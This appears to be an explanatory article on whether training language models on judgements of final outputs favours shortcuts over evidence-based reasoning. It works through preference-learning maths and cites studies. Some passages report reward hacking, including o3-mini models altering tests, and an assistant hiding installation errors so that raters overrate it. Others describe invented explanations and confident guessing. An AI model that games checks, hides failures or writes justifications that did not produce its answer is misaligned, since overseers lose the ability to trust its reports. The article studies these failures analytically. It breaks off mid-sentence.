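# Whether training on judgements of final outputs rewards shortcuts over grounded reasoning

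## How models are trained on judgements of their final outputs

A large language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. It can then continue text well but does not reliably answer questions, so developers train it further, in stages called post-training. Many of these stages adjust the model based on judgements of its finished outputs. A person may pick the better of two answers, a second model may judge in the person's place, or a program may compare the answer with a known solution. Researchers disagree about whether such training systematically makes models more likely to give answers that look right but are not based on the evidence, and about what causes this when it happens.

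Suppose a vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text, answers the question "What colour are the bananas?" twice about the same photograph of a fruit bowl. The first time, it bases its answer on the part of the photograph that shows the bananas. The second time, it doesn't use the photograph and answers "yellow" because bananas in photographs usually are. Both times it writes "The bananas are yellow", which is correct, so a rater who can see the photograph has no reason to prefer either answer and scores them equally. If someone replaced the photograph with one of green bananas, only the answer based on the image would change.

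*MDPO* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) shows a similar case in practice. After ordinary preference training, a small vision-language model disregards the image and offers what the paper calls an "educated guess". The paper compares this guess with a correct answer drawn from the image, and a careful rater could tell the two apart. The fruit bowl case is harder because the outputs are identical.

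### From preference pairs to a trained model

The basic unit of data is the preference pair, which consists of a prompt, two outputs, and a label recording which output the rater preferred. Comparing two outputs is easier than scoring one. Zhao (2026) observes in *From Approximation to Emergence* that a rater may not know whether a response deserves 7.3 or 8.1 and still confidently pick the more accurate of two.

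To turn such labels into something a computer can optimize, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assigns each output a score r and makes the probability of preferring output A to output B the logistic function of the difference in scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

A score difference of 1 gives a probability of about 0.73, and a difference of 3 gives about 0.95. Equal scores, like those of the two banana answers, give exactly one half. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the probabilities, because the formula uses only the differences between scores.

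A reward model is a model that learns these scores from preference pairs and then stands in for the rater. In the usual design, which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out in detail, developers take a language model and add a small layer that converts its internal state at the end of the text into a single number. They then adjust the whole network to reduce the loss

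−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

averaged over the data. If the chosen output scores 2 points above the rejected one, the loss is about 0.13; if it scores 2 points below, the loss is about 2.13. Training therefore pushes the network towards whatever features of prompt and output separate the chosen texts from the rejected ones. Nothing in the loss refers to the rater's reasons.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model being trained, called the policy, writes answers to a set of prompts. The reward model scores each answer, and the learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. Developers also subtract a penalty for drifting away from the reference, a frozen copy of the starting model. The penalty is a coefficient β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's probability distribution over outputs is from the reference's.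 Developers include it because the reward model is accurate only on outputs similar to those it learned from, and without a penalty the policy soon produces different ones. OpenAI's InstructGPT of 2022, the standard early example, used comparisons on about 33,000 prompts to train its reward model and about 31,000 prompts for the reinforcement learning.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches the same objective without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the known solution of the RLHF problem: the best policy multiplies the reference probability of each output by e^(r/β) and rescales, so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving that equation for r gives the score of an output as β times the logarithm of its probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference, plus a term that depends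 on the prompt alone. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only differences between scores for the same prompt, so this awkward extra term cancels. What remains is a loss on the policy itself. With A the preferred output, B the rejected one, π the policy and π₀ the reference, it reads

loss = −log σ( β · log(π(A)/π₀(A)) − β · log(π(B)/π₀(B)) ),

where every probability is conditional on the prompt. Training pushes up the probability of A relative to that of B, and it pushes harder when the policy's implied scores rank the pair the wrong way round. Only the gap between the two counts, so the probability of A can itself fall as long as that of B falls by a larger factor. Wang and colleagues often saw the preferred response lose probability in this way when they applied DPO to vision-language models. For a vision-language model the probabilities become conditional on the image too, and the formula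 otherwise stays the same.

In the fruit bowl example, if A and B are the same sentence, the two terms are equal and the loss stays at log 2 whatever the policy does, so the pair has no effect on training. If "The bananas are yellow" is preferred to "The bananas are red", training raises the probability of the yellow sentence relative to the red one, given this photograph and this question. The loss does not determine whether the wider gap comes from better use of the photograph or from a stronger expectation that bananas are yellow.

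Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the learned score with a program wherever a program can check the answer. The name dates from the Allen Institute for AI's work on its Tülu 3 models in 2024. For a mathematics problem, the policy writes out its working and puts the result in a marked box, and a short script gives a score of 1 if the result matches the known answer and 0 if not. For code, the script runs tests. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a popular algorithm for this setting, group relative policy optimization (GRPO). GRPO samples a group of outputs for the same question (64 in that work), scores each one, subtracts the group's average and divides by the group's standard deviation. The resulting number is called the advantage, and the outcome-supervised form of GRPO applies it equally to every token of the output. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*,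 works through a group of four with scores of 1, 0, 0.5 and 1, which give advantages of about 0.91, −1.51, −0.30 and 0.91. The two correct outputs receive identical advantages, even if one contains a sound derivation and the other reached the answer by luck. If all four had scored the same, every advantage would be zero.

Most current models go through several of these procedures. Tülu 3 used roughly a million preference pairs and then a short RLVR stage on about 10,000 prompts. According to Lambert, a popular recipe by 2026 is to train separate specialist models for different domains, with a great deal of reinforcement learning in each, and then have a single model learn from all of them. Preference training and answer checking can therefore be stages in training the same model, and a shortcut that one stage strengthens can survive into the next.

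### Three signals that depend only on the output

An outcome-only signal is a training signal that depends only on the final output. The term covers human preferences, reward model scores and automatic checks of the answer. Discussions often treat the three as the same, but they fail in different ways.

A human preference depends on what the rater can see and what they know. A rater needs to see the photograph to tell that "yellow" is right; otherwise they can judge only whether it is plausible. Raters notice problems that are hard to detect with a program, such as an evasive tone or a paragraph that contradicts the one before, but they cannot observe the computation that produced the text. Zhao lists other influences on the label besides the quality of the answer: ambiguity, fatigue, the task instructions, the rater's expertise and disagreement about values.

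A reward model's score is an estimate of that preference, extended to outputs that no person has compared. The estimate includes the raters' mistakes and the model's own errors. During RLHF, the policy trains against this estimate for thousands of steps, and nobody checks the scores against the photograph or the passage. Developers call it reward hacking when a policy learns to produce outputs that score well without doing what the score was meant to measure. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on an influential reasoning model, cites reward hacking as the reason for not using a neural reward model on its reasoning tasks.

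Some developers prompt a general-purpose language model to act as the judge. One widely used judging prompt, which Lambert reproduces, instructs the model to ignore the order and length of the answers, which suggests that such judges respond to both. Other developers train an outcome reward model, which estimates the probability that a solution ends in the correct answer. To train it, they label every token of a solution with the verdict on the final answer, so a derivation in which two errors cancel out is labelled "correct" throughout.

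An automatic checker with a sound answer key rejects a wrong result however well it is explained, whereas a human rater may tire or prefer a fluent explanation. But the checker covers very little of the output. The script that extracts a boxed answer works, in Lambert's words, "regardless of how the model arrived at it". *DeepSeek-R1* added a format reward, weighted equally with the accuracy reward, for putting the reasoning between designated tags. That reward encourages the model to put reasoning in the right place, but not to reason well. Checkers also make errors. They can fail a correct answer in an unexpected format, and Bista points out that a policy can exploit an incomplete set of tests for code. Most questions that people ask a chatbot have no answer key.

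Better raters, better reward models and better checkers address different problems. Giving raters more time does not fix a reward model that generalizes badly from their labels, and checking answers against a perfect answer key does not test the reasoning written before them.

Outcome supervision gives feedback only on the final result, so the same verdict applies to every step that led to it. Process supervision also gives feedback on each reasoning step, for example by having a person or a model mark it as correct, neutral or incorrect.

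### Grounded answers, shortcuts and three failures

A grounded answer depends on the relevant evidence and would change if that evidence changed. The evidence may be an image, a passage of text or a chain of valid steps. A shortcut is a way of getting approved or correct answers that bypasses this evidence and fails when the usual correlation doesn't hold. For example, guessing that a banana is yellow because most bananas are yellow is a shortcut, and it gives the wrong answer when the banana is green.

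Under these definitions, grounded reasoning can include background knowledge. If the photograph is blurred, a sensible viewer combines what it shows with what bananas tend to look like, and the answer still depends on the image. If the question were "What colour are ripe bananas usually?", guessing from background knowledge alone would be the right method, because the question would not be about the photograph. A grounded answer can also be wrong, as when a model uses the photograph but misidentifies green bananas as yellow because of warm lighting.

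Both definitions also concern what would happen if the evidence were different, so inspecting a single correct answer cannot show whether it was grounded. The investigator has to change or remove the evidence and see what the model does.

With these terms in hand, it is possible to separate three failures that critics of outcome-only training tend to discuss under one name.

The most familiar failure is that a rater approves a wrong answer. Suppose a model is asked the colour of the bananas in a photograph. They are green, but the model answers "yellow" and gets a good score because the rater only glanced at a thumbnail or never received the photograph. A more attentive or better-informed rater would have corrected this mistaken judgement.

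A model can also give a right answer without using the evidence. Suppose it is asked what colour the bananas in a photograph are, and it guesses yellow without using the photograph. If the bananas are yellow, even a careful rater will approve the answer, because it is correct. The same guess will be wrong on a later photograph of green bananas. Training on these judgements cannot distinguish guessing from using the photograph, but the claim that it ends up favouring guessing needs a separate argument.

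A model may also write an explanation that did not produce its answer. For example, it may add, "The peel in the lower left of the picture is bright yellow", although the image had no influence on its choice of colour. That sentence may even be true of the photograph. In mathematics, a model may recall the result of a similar problem and write a tidy derivation that ends in the recalled number. A rater who reads the explanation may well give the answer more credit because of it, while an RLVR checker ignores the explanation. This failure can also occur when the answer is grounded, since a model may use the photograph properly and then give a false account of how it did so.

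The three failures require different evidence and different remedies. A sound answer key prevents the approval of wrong answers on the questions it covers, but it does not address lucky guesses or invented explanations. Feedback on steps can penalize invalid reasoning, but the valid reasoning a model writes down may not be what led to its answer. An experiment in which raters approve false statements shows that their verdicts are unreliable, but not that training on accurate verdicts would teach a model to guess.

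## The view that judging only final outputs favours shortcuts

Xu (2025), in *The Policy Cliff*, makes a general argument that training only on final outputs leads to shortcuts even when every verdict is accurate. If the reward depends only on whether the final answer is correct, every route to a correct answer gets the same reward. A model can then retrieve or guess the answer, write a plausible justification afterwards and receive the full reward. Xu regards this as a rational response to an incomplete reward.

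This argument could support the conclusion that output-only training merely leaves a model's existing shortcuts in place, or that it makes shortcuts more common. The second conclusion needs more support than the first.

### Guessing under right-or-wrong grading

Guessing is the simplest case in which a grader rewards an unsupported answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare language models to students taking an exam that gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong answer or a blank. A guess with probability p of being right has an expected score of p, while "I don't know" scores 0, so guessing scores better on average whenever p is above zero, even for a stranger's birthday, where p is about 1/365. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three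 attempts.

The same reasoning applies to comparisons between models. If two models know the same things, one that always guesses will score higher on any benchmark with right-or-wrong grading than one that admits when it is unsure. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine graded this way and gave no credit for "I don't know". They argue that confident false statements survive post-training because developers optimize their models for such benchmarks. RLVR can create the same incentive directly, since its checker marks "I don't know" as wrong.

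They propose subtracting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer and stating the threshold t in the question. An answer with probability p of being correct then has an expected score of p − (1 − p)·t/(1 − t), which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. With t = 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points, so a model should answer only if it is more than 90% sure. This rule still judges only the final output. The incentive to guess instead of abstaining therefore comes from a particular way of scoring outputs, and developers can remove it without inspecting the model's reasoning.

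The argument also compares guessing only with abstaining. If a model can read the colour of the bananas from the photograph, its answer is more likely to be right than a guess, so the same grader gives it a higher score on average. Guessing scores best when the evidence is missing or the model cannot use it well. Kalai and colleagues make a similar point about search tools, which reduce false statements but leave an incentive to guess when the search fails. They also cite studies in which RLHF and DPO reduced some kinds of false statement, such as common misconceptions, so training on outputs doesn't always make models less accurate.

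### What optimization does to the odds

Whether training makes shortcuts more common depends on the rewards and on the penalty for leaving the reference model. Take a single prompt and divide the possible answers into shortcut answers, which all earn the reward r_S, and grounded answers, which all earn r_G. Let p₀ be the share of shortcut answers under the reference model and p their share after training. Training then maximizes

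p·r_S + (1 − p)·r_G − β·[p·log(p/p₀) + (1 − p)·log((1 − p)/(1 − p₀))].

The first two terms are the average reward, and the rest is the Kullback-Leibler penalty with its coefficient β. Setting the derivative with respect to p to zero gives

log(p/(1 − p)) = log(p₀/(1 − p₀)) + (r_S − r_G)/β,

and taking exponentials gives

odds after training = odds before training × e^((r_S − r_G)/β).

If raters cannot tell the two kinds of answer apart, they give them equal scores on average. The exponent is then zero and the odds do not change, so a model that starts with 30% shortcut answers ends with 30%. Shortcuts become more common only if they earn a higher reward than grounded answers (r_S > r_G).

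A small advantage in score can be enough to make shortcut answers the majority. If they score 0.2 higher and β is 0.1, training multiplies their odds by e², or about 7.4. The odds rise from 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43, to about 3.17, which is a share of 76%. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a difference of 0.2 means that raters choose the shortcut answer in only 55% of comparisons, a bias that a developer could easily miss in a few dozen labels. An advantage of the same size for grounded answers would reduce the share of shortcuts to about 5%. The table gives the final share for other values, starting from 30%.

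| Edge for shortcuts | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 26% | 5% | 1% |
| 0 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 0.02 | 30% | 34% | 39% |
| 0.2 | 34% | 76% | 96% |

The penalty also changes the guessing argument, because the result that abstaining is never optimal holds for a model that maximizes only its score. Suppose a policy either guesses or abstains on a large set of birthday questions. A guess earns 1/365 of a point on average, so with β = 0.1 training multiplies the odds of guessing by only 1.03. If guesses were right half the time, the factor would be about 148.

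The derivation assumes that shortcut and grounded answers are different texts. When they are the same sentence, as in the fruit bowl example, every mixture of the two methods scores equally well, so the objective doesn't determine how often the model uses the photograph. Training on other prompts can shift the mixture in either direction.

### Where an edge can come from

Shortcuts can come from a visible feature that raters like. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) cites evidence that annotators often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and argues that reward models inherit this bias. A confidently worded guess could then score higher than a grounded answer that mentions the poor lighting. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues found in 2024 that human approval can also rise while correctness does not.

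Such a bias helps shortcuts only to the extent that grounded answers lack the feature. Suppose that 90% of shortcut answers and 50% of grounded answers sound confident, and that confidence adds 0.5 to the score. With β = 0.1, training moves almost all the probability to confident answers. The share of shortcuts rises from 30% to about 43%, roughly their share of the confident answers before training. Reaching 76% in the earlier example required every shortcut answer to outscore every grounded one.

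Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026), in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, measured the edge of one visible feature, the phrase "rather than". After correcting for length, the phrase multiplied the odds that human raters chose a response by 1.37 in one dataset and 1.24 in another. The natural logarithm of such an odds ratio is a difference in Bradley-Terry scores, so the smaller figure corresponds to an edge of about 0.22, close to the one in the worked example. Four open reward models also scored sentences with a "rather than" clause higher than versions with a different clause of the same length.

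With β = 0.1, an edge of 0.22 should multiply the odds of using the phrase by more than 8. Zamaraeva and colleagues compared successive versions of Tülu 3 8B, an open model, and found the phrase no more frequent in the final model than before preference training. The test was small, with fewer than 50 generated papers in each of two sets, and the edge in Tülu 3's own preference data was weaker, with an odds ratio of 1.09. Still, the result is a reason not to treat an edge in the labels as proof that the trained model will amplify it. The phrase is also only a matter of style, and both grounded and ungrounded answers can use it.

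Reward models add errors of their own. In 2023, Leo Gao and colleagues showed that optimizing against a reward model eventually lowers the quality it was supposed to measure. By the odds formula, if a reward model overrates an output by 0.5 and β is 0.1, the error alone multiplies that output's odds by about 148 relative to a correctly scored alternative. Whether this favours shortcuts depends on which outputs the reward model overrates.

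A method can also gain an edge by succeeding more often. Suppose bananas are yellow in 90% of the training photographs, and the grader is always accurate. A model that reads colours correctly 98% of the time earns 0.08 more per answer by using the photograph than by always guessing "yellow". With β = 0.1, its share of guesses falls from 30% to 16%. A weaker model that reads colours correctly only 80% of the time earns 0.1 more by guessing, and its share of guesses rises to 54%. These figures assume that the model commits to one method for the whole set of photographs, because telling in advance which ones showed green bananas would already require using the images.

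So accurate judgements can either reinforce a shortcut or discourage it, depending on how often the shortcut fails in the training data and how well the model can use the evidence. Xu reviews an extreme example from coding, in which a grader checked only whether a program passed its tests. OpenAI's o3-mini models learned to alter the tests, and attempts to cheat reached nearly 80%. With a stronger grader that penalized tampering, the models learned not to cheat.

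A third source is that some features are easier to learn than others. Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, divide the features of a response into spurious ones, such as length or agreement with the user, and those that reflect the quality people want. The ideal reward depends only on the second group. But if the preferred responses in the training data are also usually longer, a reward model can reduce its loss by giving longer responses higher scores. It will then do well on similar data and badly on data where length and quality are no longer correlated.

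The Bradley-Terry loss does little to correct this. It scales the gradient from each pair by 1 − σ(m), where m is the score of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one. At the start m is 0 and this factor is 0.5. Once length alone produces a margin of 3, the factor falls to about 0.05, which leaves little gradient for learning a harder feature such as whether the answer matches the photograph. On a conflicting pair, where the shortcut and the evidence favour different answers, the margin would be −3 and the factor about 0.95. Easy features therefore have the greatest advantage when conflicting pairs are rare.

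### Incomplete rewards and training without a penalty

Without a penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring outputs. A reward advantage of 0.001 for shortcuts then has the same final effect as an advantage of 1. If shortcut and grounded answers tie exactly, any mixture of them is optimal, and the reward gives no basis for predicting which mixture will result.

Xu analyses this instability by treating text generation as a series of decisions in which the model chooses one token at each step. Small changes in the reward produce only small changes in the value of the best policy, but the policy itself can change abruptly. If two tokens are equally good at some point in the text, an arbitrarily small change in the reward can make one of them strictly better. Xu calls this the tie-breaker effect.

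Another of Xu's results covers cases where the true reward is the training reward plus a missing reward, such as one for valid reasoning. Suppose a policy is optimal for the training reward, but at some point it can reach, an action that is also optimal for the training reward would earn more of the missing reward than the policy earns on average from that point. Then the policy is not optimal for the true reward. Xu applies this to models that guess an answer and invent a derivation for it.

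The proof is sound, but it doesn't show that training will produce such a model. It assumes that the policy takes the shortcut, even though a policy that reasons properly and gets the same answers right would also be optimal for the training reward. Xu describes the shortcut as the low-effort strategy, but effort lowers the reward only if the developers penalise it.

Judging only final outputs sometimes favours shortcuts. Xu describes a method by Pranjal Aggarwal and Sean Welleck that subtracts 0.0003 from the reward for every token by which a response misses a target length. With a short target, the penalty would be about 0.2 smaller for a recalled answer that is about 670 tokens closer to the target than a full derivation. In Aggarwal and Welleck's tests, training with this penalty didn't reduce accuracy on mathematics problems, though accuracy doesn't measure whether the answers came from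 sound derivations.

GRPO can amplify a small difference in reward because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group. Suppose four answers are all correct and earn 1 point, and two of them earn an extra 0.02 for neat formatting. The mean is 1.01 and the standard deviation is 0.01, so the advantages are −1, −1, 1 and 1. A bonus of 2 points would give the same advantages. If the neatly formatted answers are the shortcuts, training pushes the model towards them as strongly as if the bonus were large.

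Xu recommends regularization, and the choice of regularizer affects what happens when outputs earn equal reward. The usual Kullback-Leibler penalty selects the optimal policy closest to the base model, so the odds stay unchanged, as in the derivation above. An entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for spreading its probability widely, instead favours roughly equal probabilities for equally rewarded outputs if there is no other penalty. If there are ten ways to write an invented derivation for every way to write a valid one, the invented derivations will then end up with about ten times the probability.

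The experiments that Xu discusses suggest that behaviour that the reward doesn't measure can change considerably. In a study by Fu and colleagues, reinforcement learning for correct answers raised the accuracy of the model Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics benchmarks from 13.6% to 28.4%. But the share of its responses that followed all the user's instructions about matters such as format fell from 16.0% to 10.5%, and three related models also followed instructions less often. If the reward had neither favoured nor discouraged following these instructions, and nothing else had changed, that share should have stayed about the same. Ignoring the instructions may have made correct answers easier to reach, or training may have altered both skills together. The results don't show which explanation is right.

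Xu also trained two versions of a vision-language model with slightly different reward models for safety, and found that they behaved very differently on tests of safety and human values. This fits the theory, but the size of the change in reward is unknown, and two training runs can differ by chance. The theory describes the best policies for a given reward but, as Xu acknowledges, not the training process that leads to them.

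### Raters who see only part of what happened

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, study a case in which the rater's limited view gives misleading behaviour an advantage. An AI assistant tries to install software, and the rater sees only a log of the results. The assistant can add a command that hides error messages. When the log contains no message, the rater doesn't know whether the assistant skipped the installation or hid a failure.

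Suppose the rater values a skipped installation at 0, a failure with a visible error at −5 and a hidden failure at −6. If the rater thinks there is a 50% chance that an empty log hides a failure, the log's expected value is −3. The empty log then scores 2 points more than the visible error, although a hidden failure is 1 point worse. Hiding the failure stops benefiting the assistant only when the rater puts that chance above 5/6, or about 83%. Lang and colleagues trained policies with a simulated rater in a similar example, and the policies stopped hiding errors at the predicted level of suspicion.

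Their general result rests on several assumptions. The rater forms a belief about what happened from what is visible, and chooses between two cases using the Bradley-Terry formula, based on the expected value of each under that belief. The same events always produce the same observations, and the developers have unlimited comparisons. The policy has access to everything that happens, and the training method incorrectly treats the rater as having the same access. Under these assumptions, training maximizes how good the behaviour looks to the rater.

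Lang and colleagues prove that when this produces a policy worse than the best one, the policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification, or both. Deceptive inflation means making the rater overestimate the policy's performance more than the best policy would. Overjustification means sacrificing real performance to stop the rater from underestimating it. For example, an assistant might fill the log with details the user doesn't want, because a silent success would look like a skipped task.

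The proof uses the fact that a policy's apparent performance minus its true performance equals its average overestimation minus its average underestimation. The trained policy looks better than the best policy but performs worse, so it must have higher average overestimation or lower average underestimation than the best policy. Lang and colleagues extend the result to DPO because it learns from the same comparisons.

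Training can sometimes correct for the rater's limited view. In four small tests with simulated raters, ordinary RLHF never found the best policy, while a method that used the rater's true beliefs found it in three, one of them by luck. But if a successful installation looks the same with and without the command that hides errors, no number of comparisons is enough to learn how much the rater would value each. Real raters are also less consistent than simulated ones, and they don't form beliefs about every detail of a complex system.

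In the fruit bowl example, the rater's limited view gives neither method an advantage, because both produce the same sentence. In the installation example, the misleading behaviour produces a different output that looks better. If the raters in this model could see everything they value, they would provide enough information to identify the best policy, and hiding errors would no longer bring an advantage.

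## The view that the data and the rater's information are at fault

In the earlier example of a model that reads colours correctly 80% of the time, guessing "yellow" earned more reward than using the photograph because 90% of the training photographs showed yellow bananas. Suppose the developers change the photographs so that only half show yellow bananas, without changing the model or the grader. Guessing now earns 0.3 less reward per answer than using the photograph. With β = 0.1, the share of guesses falls from 30% to about 2% instead of rising to 54%.

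The rival diagnosis, here called the data view, generalizes from cases like this. It holds that an outcome-only signal rewards grounded answers whenever a model needs the evidence to score well. On this view, training produces shortcuts because the model could score well without the evidence, because the rater or reward model never had it, or because the training objective let the model ignore part of its input. The other diagnosis, here called the outcome view, attributes shortcuts to judging outputs alone.

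### How a verdict on the answer can reward the reasoning

In the model of Lang and colleagues, comparisons by raters who see everything are enough to identify the best policy. For answer checking, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, prove a related theorem. Let a be the probability that valid reasoning ends in a correct answer, and b the same probability for invalid reasoning. If a share p of the model's outputs contains valid reasoning, the average reward is p·a + (1 − p)·b. With s the standard deviation of the rewards, GRPO gives, in a large group,

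average advantage of valid reasoning = (1 − p)(a − b)/s

average advantage of invalid reasoning = −p(a − b)/s.

Training makes valid reasoning more likely whenever outputs with valid reasoning pass the checker more often than outputs without it, even though the checker never reads the reasoning. Suppose 20% of outputs contain valid reasoning, and these pass 90% of the time while the rest pass 30% of the time. The average normalised advantage is then about 0.97 for outputs with valid reasoning and −0.24 for the rest.

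The theorem assumes that a is greater than b and treats all invalid reasoning as one group, but some kinds may do much better than the group's average. If recalling the answer to a similar problem works 95% of the time, its advantage in this example is about 1.07, and training favours it slightly more than a valid derivation. A defender of the data view would reply that developers should then choose problems on which recall fails.

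*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) studies a task with no such loophole. A simplified, one-layer model receives the links of two separate chains and a starting point, and earns a reward only for naming the last point of the chain that contains the starting point. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, a transformer of fixed depth cannot do this reliably in a single step. Ran-Milo and colleagues prove that training on the final answer alone leads their model to follow the chain link by link, even though wandering back and forth along it could earn nearly the same reward. The result requires enough easy examples, which start near the end of a chain. Without them, the model learns almost nothing in any practical amount of time. *Same Reward, Different Skills* (Ye, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar dependence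 on the task in a vision-language model. The model's accuracy at finding targets in images rose from 42.5% to 87.5% when the training questions required the image.

### A worked example with two features

For a photograph of green bananas, the answers "yellow" and "green" form a conflicting pair, because background knowledge, the shortcut here, favours "yellow" while the photograph supports "green". The answers "yellow" and "red" would not conflict in this way if the bananas were yellow, since the photograph and background knowledge would both favour "yellow".

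Suppose a reward model uses only two features to compare answers A and B. The grounded feature g is +1 if the evidence favours A and −1 if it favours B. The shortcut feature s is +1 if the shortcut favours A and −1 if it favours B. With weights w_g and w_s, the Bradley-Terry model gives

P(A preferred to B) = σ(w_g·g + w_s·s).

Let the rater pick the favoured answer 90% of the time when the features agree. On conflicting pairs, let q be the probability that the rater picks the answer the evidence favours. A difference in score is the logarithm of the odds of being preferred, so these two rates give two equations:

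w_g + w_s = log(0.9/0.1) = 2.20

w_g − w_s = log(q/(1 − q)).

Adding them and halving gives the grounded weight, and subtracting them and halving gives the shortcut weight.

| Rater on conflicting pairs | Equations | Grounded weight | Shortcut weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the evidence 90% of the time (q = 0.9) | w_g + w_s = 2.20; w_g − w_s = 2.20 | 2.20 | 0 |
| Chooses at random (q = 0.5) | w_g + w_s = 2.20; w_g − w_s = 0 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
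| Follows the shortcut 70% of the time (q = 0.3) | w_g + w_s = 2.20; w_g − w_s = −0.85 | 0.68 | 1.52 |

The three raters are hard to tell apart on ordinary data. If only 5% of pairs conflict, they pick the answer that the evidence favours in 90%, 88% and 87% of all comparisons. But policies trained on each rater's preferences would behave very differently on green bananas. By the odds formula with β = 0.1, training on the first rater's preferences divides the odds of the shortcut answer by more than three billion. Training on the second rater, who chooses at random on conflicting pairs, leaves the odds unchanged. Training on the third, who follows the shortcut on 70% of those pairs, multiplies them by about 4,800.

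With no conflicting pairs, there is no second equation, so the data determine only the sum of the weights. Weights of 2.20 and 0 fit every training pair as well as weights of 0 and 2.20, but the two reward models make opposite predictions about green bananas. Zhao makes the general point that preference data do not fully determine rewards outside the cases they cover.

The learning algorithm then determines how much each feature contributes to the reward. If the network represents both features equally strongly, gradient descent from zero gives each a weight of 1.10. If it represents the shortcut three times as strongly, the shortcut's contribution grows nine times as fast and reaches 1.98 of the total of 2.20. The reward model would then give the shortcut answer about an 85% probability of being preferred in a conflicting pair, although no rater had made such a choice.

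A few conflicting pairs may not be enough to estimate the shortcut weight precisely. When the rater follows the evidence and there is plenty of other data, the weight's standard error is about 0.5 with 10 conflicting pairs and 0.05 with 1,000.

### Pairs that do not require the evidence

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, tested how missing combinations affect reward models for text. They took responses from UltraFeedback, a public dataset that scores responses on several qualities, and computed the preference labels as one quarter of the truthfulness score plus three quarters of the instruction-following score. This removed rater bias as an explanation. They then varied the correlation between the two scores in the training data.

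As the correlation in the training data rose from 0 to 0.9, accuracy on new pairs of the same kind fell only from 69.3% to 67.6%, but accuracy on pairs with a negative correlation fell from 64.5% to 57.8%. The correlation in UltraFeedback as a whole is 0.63, which is high enough for this effect to matter in ordinary data. The experiment is not a pure test of shortcuts, because both qualities counted towards the reward. Even with no correlation in the training data, accuracy was lower on the negatively correlated pairs than on the others, so correlation explains only part of the gap.

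The damage can be much larger once a policy optimizes the learned reward. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained reward models for simulated robots on about 52,000 comparisons. The labels came from the true reward, and the input contained all the necessary information. The reward models agreed with 93% to 98% of new comparisons. In one task, a robot had to bring a spoon to a person's mouth. Nearly all the training examples approached from the front, so the reward model learned to favour moving the spoon further in that direction, even past the mouth and behind the head. The resulting policy succeeded 60% of the time, against 99% for a policy trained on the true reward. In an itch-scratching task, the success rates were 1% and 97%.

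More data of the same kind does not always help. In another set of simulated robot tasks, *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) tested datasets of 200 to 2,000 comparisons per task. Standard methods soon stopped improving as the datasets grew, while a method that also learned from the raters' stated reasons kept improving.

### Judges and objectives that leave the evidence out

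Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, varied the information used to calculate the reward. They trained vision-language models of four sizes to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones. One reward scored only the form of the response and favoured refusals. Another also matched keywords against a reference answer. A much larger model classed 42.6% of the smallest model's responses as reward hacking under the form-only reward, and 25.5% under the reward that used reference answers. Average quality fell at every size under the form-only reward and rose at every size with reference answers, though in one case by only 0.01 on a ten-point scale.

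Both rewards depend only on the output, so the improvement supports the data view. But extra evidence helped only if the judge could use it. When Yao and colleagues added a reward for visual details and checked those details by keyword, hacking in the smallest model rose from 25.5% to 27.7%.

Other researchers have also supplied evidence that the judge or the model had lacked. Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) found in *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF* that their reward model sometimes missed invented details, and they gave it image captions to reduce reward hacking. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts), Aaryan Chandna and colleagues repeated a well-known experiment with missing story text restored and a newer model. Training then raised accuracy from 49% to 72%.

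The training objective may also let a model ignore an input it has been given. Wang and colleagues use the term "unconditional preference" for cases where a vision-language model learns which answers to prefer without regard to the image. For text, *RRM* (2024) and *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) likewise attribute reward models' reliance on spurious features to the standard way of training them.

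Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, changed the objective to address this. They trained a decoder to reconstruct a representation of the prompt from the response, and added the reconstruction error to the Bradley-Terry loss. This raised a reward model's accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test, from 83.22% to 86.83%. The decoder ranked an original response above a stylistic rewrite 87.7% of the time, but it did no better than chance at distinguishing responses that people chose from ones they rejected. It therefore measures relevance to the prompt rather than grounding, and an answer such as "yellow" to a question about green bananas can be relevant without being grounded.

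### Errors on the pairs that matter

Someone who holds the outcome view can accept all the arithmetic in the two-feature example. The reply is that on hard tasks, the conflicting pairs are the ones raters get wrong. If so, collecting more of them could move the reward model from the first row of the table towards the third.

Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, gives a model of how this could happen:

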